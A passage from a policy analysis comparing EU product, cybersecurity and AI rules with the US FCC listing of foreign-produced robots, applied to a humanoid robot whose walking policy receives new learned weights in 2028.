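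The January 2028 update probably does not count as a "substantial modification" of the robots already sold. That term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength. A manufacturer's own planned update does not meet the first condition, even if it makes the robot walk much faster. If a customer installed a policy from another source and the change met all the conditions, the customer would take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot.

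The company still needs an assessment that covers the new weights for any robots it builds with them. If a notified body has certified the stopping policy, the company must also report any change that might affect compliance and get it approved. This update would count as such a change because the robot needs a longer distance to stop at the higher speed.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to robots. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access, protect data and commands from tampering, and fix flaws without delay. The Act also covers the manufacturer's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions. The DJI and Shark flaws were in the manufacturers' servers.

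Two of its duties directly affect learned policies. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so the company should not make customers accept a faster walking policy to get a Bluetooth patch. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

Ten months after the humanoid goes on sale, these duties begin to apply, on 11 December 2027. Robots sold before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exemption covers individual robots, not the model, so a unit the company first supplies in 2028 must comply even if its design has not changed.

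Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older products. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability. "Actively exploited" means that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on his own robot, like most of those on the G1, would therefore not trigger the duty to report.

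The company can check its own compliance. The Act requires stricter assessment for listed categories such as smart door locks and internet-connected toys that talk, but it has no category for humanoids.

Whether the update reopens the assessment depends on its effect on security. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance with its security requirements or alters the intended purpose. Its preamble also treats an update as substantial if it increases the level of cybersecurity risk, and risk under the Act includes the size of the possible loss. New weights could therefore count as substantial even if they add no connection and open no port. At 1.5 metres per second the robot carries about 51 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 14 at the old speed, so an intruder who takes control of it could do more harm, although breaking in is no easier than before.

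A security team that looked only for new flaws would miss this argument. The date also matters, because the Act's security requirements would not have applied to the robots already sold if the company had sent out the same weights in November 2027.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act (2024/1689) places its heaviest product duties on high-risk systems. For AI built into products, it uses two lists of existing EU laws, Section A and Section B. Products covered by a Section A law must meet the AI Act's technical requirements as well as those of the listed law. For products covered by a Section B law, the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to the extent that lawmakers write them into that sector's law.

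The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026/1744), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The move was meant to simplify the rules, according to the law's recital 42, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EUROGIP concludes that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the classification rule and a few other provisions still apply to AI systems covered by Section B.

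The European Parliament wanted to move every product law to Section B. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded in April that no member state supported "such a radical change", but the final law moved the machinery legislation to Section B.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and assess the systems.

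A third amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The company could not use this to reclassify its walking policy as a convenience, because if the policy failed, the 45-kilogram humanoid could fall on someone. But the classification now has little effect on the humanoid, since the Act's technical requirements don't apply even to a high-risk policy in machinery.

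The humanoid's Wi-Fi might have brought those requirements back, because the EU's radio equipment law is in Section A. Another new clause largely prevents this. An independent check no longer makes a product's AI high-risk if the check is required only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The company could still come under the AI Act by selling the humanoid for one of the sensitive uses. If it marketed a 2028 version to shops for monitoring and evaluating staff, the high-risk duties would apply to that function.

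| Law | Main duty for the humanoid | Applies from | Who checks | Does the January 2028 update reopen the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Prevent hazards, including those from foreseeable attacks | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer, plus a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | For a certified stopping policy, yes; for other changes to robots already sold, probably not |
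| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure the robot and its servers, and fix flaws | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | The manufacturer | Yes, if it raises the security risk or changes the robot's purpose |
| AI Act | No high-risk technical duties for its machinery functions | 2 August 2028 for product AI still covered | Nobody, for those functions | No |

### Whether the laws require a joint assessment

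None of the three laws expressly requires a manufacturer to assess attacks and learning failures together. The Machinery Regulation comes closest for this humanoid. It requires one risk assessment to cover both malicious attempts and the ways self-evolving behaviour may develop, and compliance depends on the outcome, because the robot must not create a hazardous situation. A manufacturer has probably not complied if it knows that the robot's policy fails to detect people in low sun but ignores the possibility that an intruder could send the robot into that sunlight.

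But the Regulation contains no instruction to test that combination. An assessor who checked the requirements one at a time might accept separate braking tests like the hospital robot's, which did not reveal the danger of images arriving late while the robot was on a wet floor.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the security assessment to consider effects on users' health and safety. It allows, but does not require, manufacturers of some products to include that assessment in one they must make under another law. The Act does not require a test of how a robot's control policy behaves when its inputs are false, although manufacturers can hardly estimate the effect on health and safety without one.

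The AI Act would have gone further. Article 15 covers robustness against errors and faults as well as resistance to attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. Article 9 requires manufacturers to consider how the Act's requirements may interact. These provisions would have given an assessor good grounds to ask for a combined test, but the Omnibus removed them, among others, for machinery.

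Even where Article 15 still applies, the law makes it easy to treat cybersecurity separately from accuracy and robustness. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer still has to show that the system is accurate and robust, but a different team can do that work with different tests.

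Standards could fill some of the gap. ISO 10218:2025, the revised safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety, so it doesn't cover a flaw that only leaks production data. Its first part covers the robot itself and its second covers complete installations. The change is useful because a safety engineer who follows the standard now has to consider whether an intruder could defeat a protective stop or a speed limit.

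The standard was written for industrial arms, including arms on mobile platforms, and does not provide a method for testing learned policies. It excludes consumer and service robots, so it would not cover the humanoid in a shop. For a humanoid in a warehouse, it could help with the arms but not with balance, which the draft ISO 25785-1 addresses. Following the standard is voluntary. Doing so creates a legal presumption that a robot complies with the Machinery Regulation only if the European Commission lists the standard for that purpose, and then only for the requirements the standard covers.

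### The FCC's listing of foreign-made robots

The German company also wants to sell its humanoid in the US. Most electronic products need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import, market or sell them there. In notice DA 26-786 of 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of listed equipment cannot get authorization.

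A group of government agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a national security determination, and the FCC concluded that the law obliged it to act. The FCC did not assess the robots itself. According to the determination, dependence on foreign robots could let somebody disrupt the US economy and national security, and weak cybersecurity could threaten critical infrastructure and people's safety.

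K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. It covers mobile machines, including humanoids and four-legged robots, that can move over the ground and operate at a distance from a person, following commands or sensor data. The robot must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and it must have all of the following:

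- a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second;
- software, on the robot or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. This expressly includes AI model weights.

The listing covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers if they fit the definition. It excludes connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. It therefore excludes table-mounted arms, even those that run a VLA model, although most of the physical experiments with poisoned models used such arms.

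A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it meets the US government's Buy American standard. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the manufacturer must build the robot in the US, and domestic components must make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. That threshold rises in 2029, to 75 percent according to Sidley, which cites the procurement rule, or to 70 percent according to K&L Gates, which cites the FCC's answers to common questions. The procurement rule is the better authority, but a manufacturer planning for 2029 should check the figure.

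Suppose the humanoid's components cost $20,000. If it were built in Ohio with $13,500 of American parts, it would be exempt from the listing until the end of 2028, even if the other $6,500 went to a foreign control computer, cameras and radio. With $12,500 of American parts, it would be covered, even if those parts included the computer, cameras and radio.

The origin of a machine's weights does not affect whether it counts as foreign, although the weights help determine whether it counts as a robot. Sidley notes that the test for foreign status depends entirely on hardware, regardless of where engineers designed the product. A humanoid built in Ohio could run a policy trained abroad, and receive new weights from abroad every week, without being covered.

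### Approval and updates in the US

The German humanoid is a new model, and parts from allied countries don't count in its favor, so the company needs a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. According to Sidley, the company has to disclose its owners, suppliers and components, and the countries where the robot's design and software originated. It also has to commit to moving production to the US, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application, and the department's decision is final.

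The deadline for applications is 1 January 2028, less than 11 months after the humanoid's European launch. Under the current rules, a foreign-made model that appears after the deadline will have no individual route to approval.

The department has granted approvals fairly quickly. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward* reports that the Swedish mower company Husqvarna received the first on 9 September 2026, 43 days after the listing, and the Indian warehouse-robot company ANSCER received the second nine days later. Neither approval expires as long as the companies keep to their plans for US production and the products pass any updated vetting.

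Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports five more conditional approvals by 26 October, four for US companies and one for a South Korean company. None of the seven companies approved so far is Chinese, and Steptoe describes none of the products as a humanoid. Some approvals cover a whole family of robots. The South Korean company's approval covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles, which may include designs that nobody has yet examined.

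Models that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026 can stay on sale, but its rules would have blocked changes to them, including security patches. On the day of the listing, the FCC therefore issued a waiver, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). Until at least 1 January 2029, manufacturers may send these robots software and firmware updates that reduce harm to US consumers, including patches and updates that keep the robots working.

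The waiver doesn't mention learned policies. New weights that stop a robot from walking into children should qualify. Weights that only let a robot climb stairs faster are a doubtful case, because they neither fix a flaw nor preserve an existing function. The manufacturer has to decide which kind of update it has, although a single round of training may make both kinds of change.

The waiver would not apply to the German humanoid, which the FCC had not authorized by July 2026. If the company obtained an approval, the robot would leave the Covered List and the FCC's ordinary rules would govern the update of January 2028. Those rules restrict changes to characteristics that the manufacturer reported for authorization, such as radio performance. New walking weights would probably need no filing, and the speed increase would not trigger a review under these rules, though it might trigger two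 in Europe.

Hardware changes are more restricted. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that a previously authorized model must stay identical to the version the FCC approved. On 22 October the FCC granted the first exception for robots, which lets Intel change the hardware of automated vehicles in its factories for one year. The changes are confidential. A manufacturer adding an independent safety controller or a second motion sensor to an older humanoid would probably need a similar exception, so the rule makes some of the best physical safeguards harder to install.

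### The evidence cited for the listing

K&L Gates describes three incidents in the determination. The first, a flaw found in household robots in early 2026, is evidently the DJI case. The second is UniPwn, which the determination links to the prospect of a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots under one attacker's control. The third is a report from April 2025 of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots, which gave remote access to their cameras and full control. ("Backdoor" here means a hidden way into the computer, not behaviour planted in a model.)

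The first two incidents show that robots sold around the world had serious flaws, though nobody has published a test in which UniPwn spread between robots. Neither shows that the place of manufacture caused the flaw. Engineers anywhere can make the mistake of leaving a server open to any customer's token. The third incident is more relevant to origin, because someone at the manufacturer may have had access that customers did not know about. It is only a possible backdoor, and poor design could explain it as well as intent could.

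To show that foreign robots are less secure, the agencies would need to compare them with similar American ones. None of the three incidents provides that comparison. A count of published flaws would also exaggerate the difference, because researchers have concentrated on Unitree.

The Vision 60, an American robot from Ghost Robotics in Philadelphia, has three high-severity security flaws. No public information shows whether it meets the 65 percent threshold, but the calculation would not reveal these flaws either way.

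### Testing the design or the place of production

The case for the EU's approach is that it is based on product features that make an attack or an accident more likely. A shared encryption key, for example, is a fault wherever the robot is made. Any manufacturer can comply by improving its product, and the duty to fix flaws continues after the sale.

Its weakness is that the company usually assesses its own compliance. Authorities can investigate and impose penalties, but often only after someone has found a problem. Unitree stopped answering the researchers who found UniPwn, so a signed declaration from such a company would reassure few buyers. The EU's rules also depend on the manufacturer wanting its robots to be secure. If a government ordered a company to sabotage its customers, the company could send malicious weights through a secure update channel, with a valid signature.

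The best argument for considering a robot's origin is that inspecting it now cannot rule out a harmful update later, and a country that depends on foreign robots cannot easily switch them off in a crisis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* supports acting before foreign robots become as common in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks.

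The FCC's test fits that argument poorly, because the danger comes from whoever controls the updates, while the test considers where the robot was assembled and what its parts cost. Sidley contrasts the test with the US rule for connected cars, which targets links to China or Russia and covers software as well as hardware. A similar rule for robots could depend on who controls the update service and the signing keys. It would restrict a robot built in Ohio if a hostile state could take control of it, but would not restrict the German humanoid.

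The table applies both tests to four invented robots, assuming that each is a new unit offered for sale in 2028.

| Robot | EU product rules | US listing |
|---|---|---|
| Well secured, built in Germany, new model | Allowed | Barred without approval |
| One key shared by the whole fleet, built in Ohio with 70 percent American components | Fails | Not covered |
| Known unpatched flaw, built in China, model authorized in the US before 28 July 2026 | Fails | May stay on sale |
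| Well secured, built in Ohio, updates controlled by a company that a hostile state can direct | May pass | Not covered |

The listing applies only to new models (third row), so an older robot with a poor design can remain on sale in the US while the FCC refuses its better-protected successor. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing also does not affect robots people already own or purchases by the federal government. Protecting existing owners is reasonable, but the robots researchers have already broken into are among those the listing affects least. If the waiver expires in 2029 without an extension, existing owners may also stop receiving patches.

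China calls the listing protectionist. The rule names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* and Constantin's *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (2026) both say it is widely understood to target China. The terms of approval support China's charge because they include new jobs and factory space, which don't help the Department of War judge whether an outsider could take control of a robot.

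American supporters of the listing openly acknowledge its economic benefit. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. In a collection of supportive statements the FCC published, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, a US competitor of Unitree, praises a policy "in support of the domestic robotics industry and national security". Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports that on 28 October President Trump also ordered trade negotiations over robots and raised the possibility of tariffs.

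The security concern can be valid even if the import restrictions also have an economic motive. A country with no robot industry of its own would have few alternatives if it had to stop using foreign machines. That risk justifies spending money on domestic production, and perhaps some trade protection, but it is not evidence that an American humanoid is harder to hijack than a foreign one.

The listing may also make independent testing harder. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development without authorization, down from 4,000. Forty would be enough for a security laboratory, but a developer might have to leave the US to test a new control policy for rare failures across a large fleet in many buildings.
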